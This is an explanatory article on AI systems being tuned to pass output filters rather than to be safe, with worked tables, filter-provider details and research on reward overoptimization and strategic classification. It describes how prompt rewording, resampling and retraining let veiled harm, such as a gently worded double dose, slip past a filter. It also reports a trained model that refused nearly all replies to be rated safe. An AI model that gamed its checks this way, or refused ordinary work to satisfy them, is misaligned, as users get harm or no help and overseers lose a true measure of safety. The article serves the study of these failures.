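# Tuning AI systems to pass an output filter instead of to be safe

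## Output filters and how systems come to be tuned to them

An output filter is a program that checks an AI model's text before a user reads it and blocks whatever it scores as too likely to be harmful. Many filters are classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples to tell harmful text from harmless text. Others are lists of forbidden words, or language models instructed to grade the text. Cloud companies offer filters alongside the models they rent out, so a firm that builds a tutoring app or a customer-service bot on someone else's model can usually add one.

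Such a firm, the deployer, has little control over how the filter classifies a text, but it can change the texts that reach the filter. It can rewrite the model's instructions, discard bad replies and request new ones, or retrain the model. As it does so, the filter blocks fewer replies. These changes may make the product safer, or they may leave it producing harmful replies that the filter does not detect. The number of blocked replies can fall by the same amount in either case.

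### From question to reply

Suppose someone types a question into a pharmacy's chatbot. The product sends the question, along with a system prompt (standing instructions that the user never sees), to the generator, meaning the model together with its prompt and settings. The generator writes a reply and the filter scores it. If the score is under a threshold, the product delivers the reply. Otherwise the user gets a stock message.

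Commercial services often check the user's input as well as the model's reply. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Amazon's filter checks the input first, and the service discards the model's work if the input fails. If the input passes, the filter checks the reply. The service then returns the reply unchanged, masks sensitive details in it, or replaces it with a message the deployer wrote in advance.

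Filters usually give a graded score rather than a yes or no. In a sample from Google's *Safety and content filters*, the filter rated one reply on hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content. It put the probability of dangerous content at 0.95 and the severity at 0.43, and blocked the reply. Google sorts both numbers into four levels, from negligible to high, and the deployer picks the level at which blocking starts. Google's simpler developer service blocks replies based on probability alone. So, in an example from Google's *Safety settings*, "The robot punched me" might score higher than "The robot slashed me up", though a reader could well find the second more severe.

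Deployers can adjust a filter only within limits. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes a service that by default blocks text of medium or high severity in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Any customer can make the threshold stricter or looser, separately for prompts and replies, and can add lists of blocked words. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off or to have it label text without blocking it. Changing these settings does not retrain the classifier.

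### What the deployer can count

Every output is either harmful or harmless, and the filter either blocks it or passes it, so there are four possible combinations. The numbers here are invented, for a product that produces 10,000 outputs a week.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Harmless | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 218 | 9,782 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful outputs that the filter blocks, here 120 of 200, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it blocks, 98 of 9,800, or 1%. The block rate is the share of all outputs that it blocks, 218 of 10,000, or 2.18%. If *h* is the share of outputs that are harmful, the three fit together like this:

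block rate = *h* × recall + (1 − *h*) × false positive rate

So the block rate can fall because there is less harm, because the filter catches less of it, or because the filter raises fewer false alarms. Recall can drop without any change to the filter, since it depends on which harmful outputs the generator produces. If a revision halves the number of harmful outputs in the table and leaves both error rates unchanged, the filter blocks 159 outputs and misses 40 harmful ones. If the revision instead leaves the number of harmful outputs unchanged but halves the recall, the filter blocks 158 outputs and misses 140 harmful ones. A deployer who sees only the number of blocked outputs cannot tell which has happened.

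A deployer is in roughly this position. Microsoft's monitoring page charts the number of blocked requests, the block rate, both by category, and the severity of everything the filter flagged, including text it let through. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* lists counts of requests and of those in which the filter intervened. All of these figures come from the filter's own classifications. The 80 harmful outputs that it misclassified as harmless are mixed in with the ordinary traffic and go unnoticed until somebody reads a sample of what passed.

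Even for blocked outputs, the deployer sees only the total of 218, not how it divides into 120 correct blocks and 98 false alarms. Reading the blocked replies would show the split, but the deployer generally cannot read them. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, an ordinary call returns no text when the filter has acted, and Google also withholds blocked text. Some outputs also pass because no filter checked them. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the deployer learns of this only by checking the results for an error message.

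### Why deployers want fewer blocks

To users, a block looks like the product failing to answer. One reason Microsoft gives for monitoring is that customers have to balance the filter against the experience of people who are doing nothing wrong. Complaints follow when the balance is off. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (2026) reported on Microsoft's support forum that a product for booking medical appointments kept refusing legitimate requests, although its filter was already at the most permissive setting for violence and self-harm. A Microsoft moderator offered to look at the prompts. The other advice was aimed at stopping the refusals by switching off the attack detector, applying for permission to disable filtering, or trying an older model. One person who replied thought that the refusals came from a safety layer in the model and not from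 the adjustable filter, so the thread is better evidence of the pressure on deployers than of a filter's mistakes.

Blocks also cost money. When AWS's filter stops a reply, the deployer still pays for generating it and for the filter's checks of both the prompt and the reply. A deployer may also have contractual reasons to keep a filter on. Microsoft's promise to support customers in copyright disputes can depend on running its filter for protected code, so a deployer that wants fewer blocks has to change the generator instead. OpenAI applies a harsher sanction to risky requests, at present mainly in biology and chemistry. Under OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation whose requests to GPT-5 repeatedly land in a high-risk class gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it loses access to the model. That check applies to requests and not to outputs,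 but a business that has received a warning has a strong reason to reduce the number of flags from the provider's classifiers.

Products become so closely tied to their filters partly because deployers have no other measure of safety that is as easy to get. OpenAI's moderation service is free and can attach harm scores to each reply as the model generates it. To have a pharmacist read the same replies, deployers would have to pay again after every revision. Microsoft advises customers to look for the harms specific to their product and to measure them again once a filter is in place, but deployers can already see the block rate, which reflects a change within hours.

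### Four ways the filter shapes the generator

Google notes that its filters "don't directly influence the model's behavior" and that a block sends no feedback to the model. The filters influence the model indirectly, through what the deployer does after a block.

Any team can rewrite a model's prompt, even one that rents the model and cannot change its weights, the numbers set by training. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, observes that a few people usually do this informally and by hand, and tried automating it. A search program tried combinations of four optional safety instructions and three filter settings on a small open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. It aimed to lower a score, nine tenths of which came from how often a classifier called the final replies harmful. The same classifier did the blocking, so, as Abdulkadir points out,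 the measurement seldom caught the classes of harmful output that the filter missed. The classifier also seems to have flagged harmless replies. On prompts that try to talk a model out of its rules, it flagged 98% of replies with no filter in place, and still flagged about 90% when the filter replaced every reply scoring 0.5 or more with a canned refusal. The classifier reads the prompt together with the reply, so it was probably flagging the refusals.

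Providers encourage a milder form of rewriting. For blocked requests about biology or computer security, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* recommends a narrower scope and fewer details, but cautions that rewording a forbidden request does not make it permitted.

A deployer can also leave the prompt alone and ask again until an output passes. Guardrails AI, which makes software for checking model outputs, has automated this with the `reask` option described in its *Use on_fail actions*. The software composes a new request based on the check that failed and sends it to the model. In the worked example, a developer asks for a made-up person with an email address while a validator checks for personal information. The second attempt passes, but it has placeholder tags in place of the name and email address, so the developer still doesn't have the made-up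 person they requested. Microsoft's service allows a cruder version, in which a developer requests several replies at once, sees which ones the filter stopped, and shows the user one of the others.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, makes the filter's influence permanent. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes collecting replies from a large model, keeping those that fit the developer's criteria, and training a smaller model on them. If passing a filter is one of the criteria, the smaller model learns from whatever the filter let through, including the harm it missed. Sometimes the provider requires the training data to pass a filter. Microsoft stops a training job if the data fails its harm checks, and asks the developer to fix the data and try again. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer describes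 cutting a training set from 120 lines to 15 to get it accepted. Another, in *Usage policy violations with fine-tuned model*, had run every prompt in the training data through OpenAI's moderation service but still got occasional violent or discriminatory replies. The developer suspected that the service had missed abusive material in the data. Both accounts are anecdotes, and neither developer measured anything.

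OpenAI also tests the finished model. It scores replies in 13 categories and refuses to deploy a model that fails too often in any of them. Under the heading "How to pass safety checks", it suggests using the list of failed categories to decide what to retrain. (OpenAI is now winding down this fine-tuning platform, though existing customers can go on training models for some months.)

The most direct way to tune a system to a filter is to use the filter's verdict as a reward. In reinforcement learning, each of a model's replies is scored, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more common. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training a small model, Qwen3-4B, against the Qwen3Guard filter. A reply scored 1 if the filter rated both the model's reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. With the reasoning mode off, the share of replies that a different filter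 rated safe rose from 65% to 100%, but the refusal rate rose from 13% to 97%, because refusing was the surest way to be rated safe. A second reward, which also scored helpfulness and penalised refusals, brought the refusal rate down to 5%. The team kept Qwen3Guard out of the evaluation to reduce the risk that good results would only show that the model had learned to pass that filter.

### Improvement and gaming

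A parent asks the pharmacy's chatbot how much liquid paracetamol to give a small child. The generator produces a blunt instruction to give twice the right dose, and the filter blocks it.

One developer responds by adding the manufacturer's dosing table to the system prompt, along with an instruction to refer parents to the pharmacist. The chatbot now gives the correct dose and the referral, and the filter passes its answer. Another developer notices that the blocks cluster on dosage questions, decides that the chatbot sounds too brusque, and asks for a warmer, more tentative tone. The chatbot now says that many parents find a certain amount helpful, and the filter passes this answer even though the amount is still double the right dose.

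Both revisions lower the block rate equally. In the table, the first moves an output from harmful and blocked to harmless and passed. This is an improvement, meaning a change that lowers the block rate because fewer outputs are harmful. The second moves an output from harmful and blocked to harmful and passed. This is gaming, meaning a change that lowers the block rate without making outputs less harmful. Gaming can be unintentional. The second developer may believe that the tone was the problem, and the fall in blocks would seem to confirm it.

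The example is fairly realistic. None of Microsoft's four standard categories covers medical error, so a filter built on them would most likely stop a dosage reply for resembling talk of overdose, regardless of whether the dose was correct. Microsoft also has a check that compares a reply with source documents, which would come closer to catching a wrong dose, but it is in preview and off by default.

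Under these definitions, if the filter blocked a correct dose and a developer reworded the reply until it passed, that would count as gaming, even though it would harm nobody and help the parent. The lower block rate would still not be evidence of a safer chatbot. A chatbot that refused every question about medicine would count as an improvement, even though it would be less useful, because the definitions cover only harm.

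Ordinary tuning differs from an attack on the filter. Microsoft defines a user prompt attack as a prompt designed to make the model do what its training or instructions rule out. The attacker deliberately looks for a gap in the filter to get a harmful reply, and the attack affects one conversation. A deployer who tunes a system to make a working product may never learn that there was a gap, yet the tuning changes the replies that every user gets. Successful attacks therefore prove that filters have gaps, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary revision leads to harmful replies that the filter misses.

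It also matters whether the filter changes along with the generator. Google does not update the adjustable filter of a model version after releasing it, so a deployer who stays on that version revises against a fixed filter. AWS updates the models behind its filters from time to time, and customers get the new ones automatically. Microsoft does not train its filter on customers' prompts or replies without their consent, so by default the chatbot's new way of phrasing a double dose would not reach the filter's training data. A provider could adapt its filter to the warmer tone if it kept labelling new replies from the revised chatbot and retraining on them. If the filter is fixed, the wrong dose keeps passing for as long as the chatbot phrases it that way.

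## What selection by a fixed filter does to the harm that remains

The mildest way to tune a generator to its filter is to keep the outputs that pass and discard the rest. Nobody rewords harmful replies to get them through, and harm usually becomes rarer. But the filter removes only the harm it recognises, so the more a deployer selects with it, the less it protects against the harm that remains.

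### Two rounds of selection

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a generator produces 10,000 outputs, 400 of them harmful. In 300 of these the harm is overt, as in an explicit threat, and the filter blocks 95% of them. In the other 100 the harm is veiled, as in the gently worded suggestion of a double dose of paracetamol, and the filter blocks only 20%. It also blocks 2% of the harmless outputs.

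| | Produced | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt harm | 300 | 285 | 15 |
| Veiled harm | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Harmless | 9,600 | 192 | 9,408 |
| Total | 10,000 | 497 | 9,503 |

Filtering reduces harmful outputs from 4% of what the generator produces to 1.0% of what passes (95 of 9,503). It also raises the share of harmful outputs that are veiled from a quarter to 84%.

Now the deployer fine-tunes the generator on the 9,503 outputs that passed. Assume that the retrained generator produces the three classes in the same proportions as its training data, and that blocking is random within each class, so the filter still has a 20% chance of catching any veiled output. Of the next 10,000 outputs, about 100 are harmful, 16 overt and 84 veiled, and the filter catches only 32 of them. Its recall has dropped from 76% to 32%, although the filter has not changed. A second round of filtering and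 retraining reduces harm to 0.7% of the generator's outputs and recall to 21%.

| | Original generator | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs per 10,000 | 400 | 100 | 70 |
| Veiled outputs among them | 100 | 84 | 69 |
| Filter's recall | 76% | 32% | 21% |
| Block rate | 5.0% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Harm among outputs that pass | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The block rate more than halves after one round, while the harm that reaches users falls only from 1.0% to 0.7%. The share of blocks that are false alarms rises from 39% to 86%. A deployer who could read the blocked outputs would find mostly harmless text and might well decide to loosen the filter.

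Neither assumption is quite true. A real classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so the veiled outputs that passed probably have something in common. If the retrained generator picked up their style, recall would fall below 32%, and if it repeated them word for word, recall would be zero. A generator may also fail to reproduce the mix of outputs it was trained on. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators trained only on pictures that a filter had labelled safe still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time, and a much stricter filter on the training data lowered this only to 13.6%. A text generator that behaved this way would produce more harm than the example predicts.

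Ball and Haupt (2025) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that fine-tuning a model to be filtered less often also pushes its outputs to just inside the filter's threshold, where the filter makes most of its mistakes, both passing harmful text and blocking harmless text. They prove that, if the threshold is well chosen and the filter's score tracks harm, the model and filter together are least useful for outputs right at the threshold. They propose rewarding outputs for scoring far from the threshold on either side, including text so plainly harmful that the filter is sure to stop it. In tests on four small models, this reduced the harm that got through. However, the main experiments compare this method with untuned models, so they don't measure how far tuning a model to pass the filter pushes its outputs towards the threshold.

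### When harm falls and when it rises

Bayes' rule gives the harm rate among outputs that pass. As before, *h* is the share of outputs that are harmful. Write *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate. A share *h*(1 − *r*) of all outputs is harmful and passes, and a share (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*) is harmless and passes. Dividing the harmful passes by all passes gives

harm rate given a pass = *h*(1 − *r*) / [*h*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)]

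With *h* = 0.04, *r* = 0.7625 and *f* = 0.02, this is 0.0095 / 0.9503, or 1.0%.

The rule is easier to use with odds. *Odds Law* (2026) states that passing a check multiplies an answer's odds of being correct by the ratio of the check's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers. Here the filter accepts 98% of harmless outputs and 23.75% of harmful ones, so the ratio is 4.1 and the odds that an output is harmless rise from 24 to 1 to 99 to 1. After one round of retraining, the filter accepts 68% of harmful outputs, and the ratio falls to 1.4.

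Selection lowers the overall harm rate whenever the filter's recall exceeds its false positive rate. Most filters meet this condition easily on the outputs of an untuned generator. But if the filter blocks a particular class of harm less often than it blocks harmless text, that class becomes more common relative to harmless text in every round, even while total harm falls.

Suppose that the filter never blocks 20 of the 100 veiled outputs and blocks a quarter of the other 80. The first table stays the same. If the deployer keeps filtering and retraining, total harm falls for 14 rounds, to about 0.3%, and then starts to rise, because the filter now blocks harmless outputs more often than the remaining harmful ones. The ratio of unblockable to harmless outputs grows by only about 2% per round, so the unblockable outputs would need about 300 rounds to make up half of the generator's output.

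Few deployers will retrain 300 times, but the change is in the direction that a general result predicts. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) describes each round of selection and retraining as multiplying the probability of high-scoring outputs, then rescaling so that all probabilities add up to one. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that a model retrained repeatedly on only the outputs selected this way converges on whatever the selector scores highest. In their experiments, this retraining amplified the selector's biases.

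They also show that adding real data in every round keeps the model within a bounded distance of the best fit to that data. In the example, a deployer could make half of the training set unfiltered outputs from the original generator. Recall would then fall only to 67%, but 2.5% of the retrained generator's outputs would be harmful. Users would see more harm than after training on passing outputs alone (0.85% against 0.70%). Preserving a filter's recall this way doesn't help users, because it works by giving the filter more harmful outputs to catch.

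Within a few rounds, total harm rises only if some other pressure favours harmful outputs that pass. The most likely pressure is usefulness. A chatbot that names a dose may well seem more useful than one that refers the parent to a pharmacist, even when the dose is wrong. Suppose the deployer ranks the passing outputs by a usefulness score and trains on the best. In the first round, the score would have to favour harmful outputs by a factor of more than 4.1 to cancel out the filter's effect. By the second round a factor of 1.4 is enough, and by the third 1.2. Because the filter's effect shrinks each round, a slight bias in the usefulness score that was too weak to raise the harm rate at the start can raise it later.

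### Asking again until an output passes

A deployer who resamples blocked replies gets the same 1.0% harm rate among delivered replies without any retraining, provided that each attempt is a fresh draw from the same mix. Allowing a second attempt cuts the share of requests that end in the stock refusal message from 5% to about 0.25%, but extra attempts don't lower the harm rate. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) makes the same point about checking solutions to problems: if a system keeps trying until the checker accepts, its accuracy approaches the share of accepted solutions that are correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) calls this limit the precision ceiling.

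Each retry answers the same question, so real attempts are not draws from one common mix. Suppose 300 particular questions always draw an overtly harmful reply, and the filter lets through 5% of these replies. With a single attempt, 5% of the questions end in a harmful reply. With five attempts, 23% do, and with no limit on attempts, all of them do. On such questions, resampling gives harmful replies more chances to pass the filter, so refusing after the first block would be safer.

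### Why the old miss rate no longer applies

Multiplying the retrained generator's harm rate by the filter's previously measured miss rate can underestimate the risk after tuning. In the example, the harm rate is 1.0% and the filter missed 24% of harm when the deployer last tested it, which gives an estimate of about 24 harmful outputs in 10,000 getting past the filter. The actual number is 68. The estimate is too low because the deployer measured the miss rate on the original generator's harm, which was mostly overt.

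*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that multiplying miss rates in this way is valid only if the layers of protection fail independently. Here the filter chose the training data, so the generator's remaining failures are largely ones the filter also misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the same concern about AI safety techniques in general, because combining several helps much less if they tend to fail together.

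Safety layers can share failures even before any tuning. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes Knight and Leveson's classic experiment, in which programmers independently wrote versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on hard cases. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports a related overlap in language models. One monitor's internal signal for harm differed by 0.72 standard deviations between harmful requests the model refused and similar ones it answered. Retraining the monitor cut the gap to 0.12, but it then wrongly flagged about 10% of harmless requests in a test of alarming wording, compared with at most 4% for untrained monitors.

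*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models a series of checks that an answer must pass. Some wrong answers are harder to catch, and those that survive the early checks are mostly the hard ones, so each further check catches a smaller share of the wrong answers that reach it. The two-class example works the same way, with rounds of retraining in place of checks. In one of Han's calculations, half of the answers are wrong and a single check catches 70% of the wrong ones. If five such checks were independent, about 0.24% of the accepted answers would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between two checks' verdicts on the same wrong answer, the figure is 4.7%, roughly 20 times as high.

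Errors that always pass limit what any number of checks can achieve. Extra checks can even do damage if they keep rejecting good answers while the worst errors get through, as happens after the fourteenth round in the example above. Han tested the theory on simulated data, so the factor of 20 illustrates the mistake and doesn't estimate its size in any product. The practical advice is to measure a check's miss rate on the generator's own errors, and to prefer a different kind of check to another copy of the same one. For a deployer, that means remeasuring recall on the revised generator's outputs after each round of tuning.

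### How far tuning has moved the generator

Researchers often measure the pressure on a model by how far its outputs have moved from where they started, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output, this measure takes the probability that the tuned system produces it, divides by the probability that the original did, and takes the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the tuned system's outputs. It is zero if nothing has changed.

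Resampling until an output passes multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, one divided by the probability of a pass. The KL divergence from the original model is therefore minus the logarithm of that probability, as *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) shows. The paper also shows that no other way of producing only passing outputs gives a smaller divergence. In the example, the divergence is −log 0.9503, or 0.051 in natural logarithms. After one round of retraining, the generator matches only the proportions of the three classes, and its divergence is smaller, about 0.024. Both divergences are small, even though the change cut the filter's recall from 76% to 32%.

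In best-of-*n* selection, the deployer generates *n* outputs and keeps the one with the best score. Researchers commonly gave its KL divergence from the original model as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 0.64 for four outputs and 5.9 for a thousand. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper limit. In its counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most return the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large *n* is.

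The correction matters for filters that return only pass or fail. Choosing among four outputs with such a filter can't move the example generator by more than 0.051, a twelfth of the value the formula gives, because all passing outputs tie. If the filter returns a graded score and the deployer always takes the lowest-risk output, selection keeps moving the generator well past the point where every candidate would pass.

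### Weights, selection and prompts

Deployers can also rewrite the prompt or retrain the weights, and it would help to know which method is most likely to exploit a filter's mistakes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) puts all three methods into one framework. Each method changes how likely the system is to deliver each output, and each has a budget, such as the amount of training, the number of samples or the length of the prompt. Wahi then asks how far the average score can rise above the average true quality within that budget.

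If the scorer's error has a limited range, a small KL divergence rules out a very large new error, because the gap between score and quality can change by at most that range times the square root of half the divergence. This limit is loose. In the example, if a pass counts as a score of 1 and a harmless output as a true quality of 1, the limit allows resampling to change the gap by up to 0.32, but the actual change is 0.02.

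Distance also doesn't show which method is more vulnerable. Wahi's counterexample has three equally likely outputs, all worthless, and a scorer that mistakenly gives the second one full marks. One method can raise the first output's probability to 70%, a KL divergence of 0.280. This makes the second output less likely, so the gap between average score and true value never exceeds the initial 1/3. The other method can only raise the second output's probability from 33% to 40%, a divergence of 0.013, but its gap grows to 0.4.

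In a larger example with five outputs, the ranking of the methods depends on which outputs the scorer overrates. When it overrates two rare outputs, selection first raises true quality from 0.31 to 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10 as *n* grows. Under a flexible stand-in for weight training, quality rises to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. Under a restricted stand-in for prompting, which can't concentrate on the rare outputs, quality ends at 0.60. But when the scorer overrates the most common output, quality declines under all three methods, and ends at 0.04 under the restricted one.

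If one method can produce every behaviour that another can, its worst case is certain to be at least as bad, though an actual search may never find it. The illustrations are calculations without a language model (Wahi has separately reported on prompt tuning in a real product), but a single counterexample is enough to refute a general ranking of methods. The most useful consequence for deployers is that limiting the length of a prompt edit doesn't limit how far behaviour moves, since one added line can change every reply.

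### When a higher score means worse outputs

In the two-round example, each round of selection lowers harm, though by less each time. But research on reward models, which score outputs for general quality, has found that stronger selection can eventually make outputs worse. The best-known demonstration is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in bulk, so they used one large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller ones, using best-of-*n* or reinforcement learning. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

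For best-of-*n*, the gain in quality followed *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the scorer. Quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β). The team chose this formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the curve out to 60,000. They suggest that random noise in the scorer accounts for some of the lost gain but can't by itself explain a decline. They mainly attribute the decline to optimisation producing outputs unlike those the scorer learned from, for which its scores no longer track quality. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for similar results, so they too warn against comparing methods by KL divergence.

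*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that the best achievable quality rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root grows by only 40% over this 500-fold range. If harm filters behave similarly, even a large increase in labelled data will postpone the decline only modestly.

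Quality need not decline. If a scorer overrates every output by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so selecting by its score does no damage. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) set out when a decline occurs. They order outputs by score and ask whether true quality rises or falls as the score increases. If quality rises at both ends of the range, more selection keeps helping. If it falls at both ends, selection does harm from the start. If it rises at the low end and falls at the high end, selection first helps and then hurts. If it falls at the low end and rises at the high end, selection first hurts and then helps.

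The condition at the bottom of the score range is too simple for practical use. If quality rises over only the lowest tenth of scores and falls steadily over the rest, taking the higher-scoring of two outputs is worse than taking one at random. The condition at the top is more dependable, because with enough samples the selected output nearly always comes from there. In one test, the team made a scorer that was accurate except among the top 5% of 60,000 responses, which it ranked in reverse. With about 50 or more samples, a softer rule that didn't always take the top score gave 10% better true quality than always taking it.

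When a deployer selects by a filter's graded score, the remaining harm therefore depends on the outputs that the filter rates safest. If those are mostly refusals and plain facts, stronger selection is safe, though it may make the product less useful. If they include confident, polite advice with the wrong dose, selection will eventually favour it. Khalaf and colleagues offer a way to calculate where to stop strengthening selection, but it requires true quality scores for a sample of outputs, which a deployer can't get from the filter.

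## When a fixed test rewards improvement and when it rewards gaming

Selection only keeps or discards what the generator already produces. A deployer who rewrites a prompt also chooses what to change, and some changes do more than others to get outputs past the filter. Economists and computer scientists have studied the same situation with people in the deployer's place, such as loan applicants who know how a lender scores them. In their theory, called strategic classification, one side announces a rule, and the other spends effort or money to change what the rule measures and get a better result.

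Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* that in the original 2016 model, changing an applicant's measurements never changes their creditworthiness. Newer models, including theirs, allow for real change, since paying off a debt can raise a credit score and also make the borrower more likely to repay. In their model, an applicant below the threshold changes their measurements only if approval is worth the cost, and then only enough to reach the threshold. With an output filter, the filter's provider sets the rule and the deployer adapts to it.

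### Which kinds of effort a rule can reward

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) describe an agent who divides a limited amount of effort among several activities. Each activity raises one or more features, with diminishing returns. The evaluator sees only the features and decides how to combine them into a score, and the agent divides its effort to get the highest score.

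Their example is a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark alone and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark alone. Dishonesty raises either mark faster, but matching an hour of studying on both takes 80 minutes, 40 of cheating and 40 of copying. A teacher who weights the two marks properly can therefore get the student to study. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, 48 minutes of dishonesty would match an hour of studying, and no grading scheme could get the student to study.

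The general condition uses the same comparison. Let α<sub>ki</sub> be the amount that an hour of activity *k* contributes to feature *i*. For the activity *j* that the evaluator wants to encourage, find the mix of hours *y* that takes the least time while doing at least as well on every feature:

κ<sub>j</sub> = minimum of Σ<sub>k</sub> y<sub>k</sub>, subject to Σ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>ki</sub>y<sub>k</sub> ≥ α<sub>ji</sub> for every feature *i*, with no y<sub>k</sub> negative

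This number is never more than 1, because an activity can always replace itself. If it is below 1, the agent will put no effort into the activity under any rule that rewards higher features. If it equals 1, some rule makes the activity a best choice, and that rule can be a weighted sum of the features. The size of the budget affects which weights work, but not whether such weights exist.

Suppose a filter adds up two risk scores, one for wording and one for substance. The deployer wants the lowest possible total and can spend time on three activities.

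| One hour of | Lowers wording score by | Lowers substance score by |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 3 | 0 |
| Removing harmful content | 1 | 2 |
| Adding disclaimers | 0 | 4 |

If we ignore disclaimers for now and give wording a weight of 1 and substance a weight of *w*, an hour of rephrasing lowers the total by 3 and an hour of removal lowers it by 1 + 2*w*. Removal therefore lowers the total faster only when *w* is greater than 1. If the filter scored wording alone, rephrasing would always be faster, however strict the threshold, because 20 minutes of it would lower the total as much as an hour of removal.

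The disclaimers change the result, perhaps because the substance score counts "ask your pharmacist" as careful advice even when the dose beside it is wrong. Twenty minutes of rephrasing and 30 minutes of disclaimers now match an hour of removal on both scores, so κ is 5/6. Removal beats rephrasing only if *w* is above 1, and beats disclaimers only if *w* is below 1/2, so no weight works. If an hour of disclaimers lowered the substance score by only 2.5, any weight between 1 and 2 would work. A second score therefore helps only if faking it takes enough effort.

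A filter's final decision is either pass or block, and Kleinberg and Raghavan leave open which rules work when there are only two outcomes. Their negative result still applies to a deployer who wants to pass with the least work, because the substitutes reach the same scores in less time. Their positive result is weaker here, because the deployer gains nothing by removing more harm from an output that already passes. Kleinberg and Raghavan also doubt that keeping the rule secret will work for long, because people can infer much of it from the decisions.

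### What causes harm and what accompanies it

The effort model assumes that the evaluator knows which activities are worth encouraging. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, ask what it takes to know this. They count a response as improvement if it raises true quality, and as gaming if it changes only the classification. Suppose an employer favours programmers who contribute to open-source projects. This rule rewards improvement if contributing makes people more skilled, but gaming if skilled people merely tend to contribute more. Past records of skill and contributions can look the same in both cases.

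Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who could reliably design rules that reward improvement could also work out cause and effect. Their proof considers someone who knows which variables are linked but not which way the influence runs, and who has a procedure that either finds a rule that improves a given target or reports that none exists. For each linked pair, this person makes one variable the target and sets up the problem so that people can change only the other. If the procedure finds a rule, the other variable influences the target, and if it finds none, the influence runs the opposite way. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect. They don't conclude that good incentives are impossible, since experiments can settle causal questions, but they think that attempts without any causal reasoning are unlikely to succeed.

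A filter may respond to what makes an output harmful or to something that usually accompanies harm. If the wrong doses in the filter's training texts mostly came in a blunt tone, a classifier that responds to the dose and one that responds to the tone would fit the labels equally well. The provider could tell them apart by changing the dose in a text, keeping the tone the same, and checking whether the score changes. A classifier that responds to the dose rewards the developer who gave the pharmacy's chatbot a dosing table, while one that responds to the tone also rewards the developer who only made the chatbot sound gentler.

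Even a filter that measures the wrong thing can sometimes lead to improvement. Miller and colleagues give an example of a rule that scores only a by-product of quality. Quality rises if changing it together with the by-product is easier than changing the by-product alone, and falls if the two changes interfere with each other. A filter that scores only tone might still lead a deployer to paste in the manufacturer's dosing table, if that were the quickest way to get calm, factual replies.

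### Close to the threshold

The easiest response also depends on how far a product is from passing. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who can manipulate their score, improve, or do nothing. Improvement takes more effort than manipulation but tends to raise the score further, and the effect of either is uncertain.

Suppose passing is worth 1, improvement takes effort worth 0.5, and manipulation takes effort worth 0.2. Just below the threshold, improvement is sure to succeed, for a net gain of 0.5. If manipulation succeeds four times in five, its net gain is 0.6, so manipulation is better. Further away, improvement might succeed nine times in ten and manipulation only twice in five. The net gains are then 0.4 and 0.2, so improvement is better. If improvement took effort worth 0.8, manipulation would be better in both places. Alhanouti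 and Naghizadeh prove that people closest to the threshold manipulate whether improvement takes little effort or a lot, and that nobody improves if it takes too much. A deployer whose replies score only slightly too high for the filter is in a similar position, because softening a few words will probably be enough to pass.
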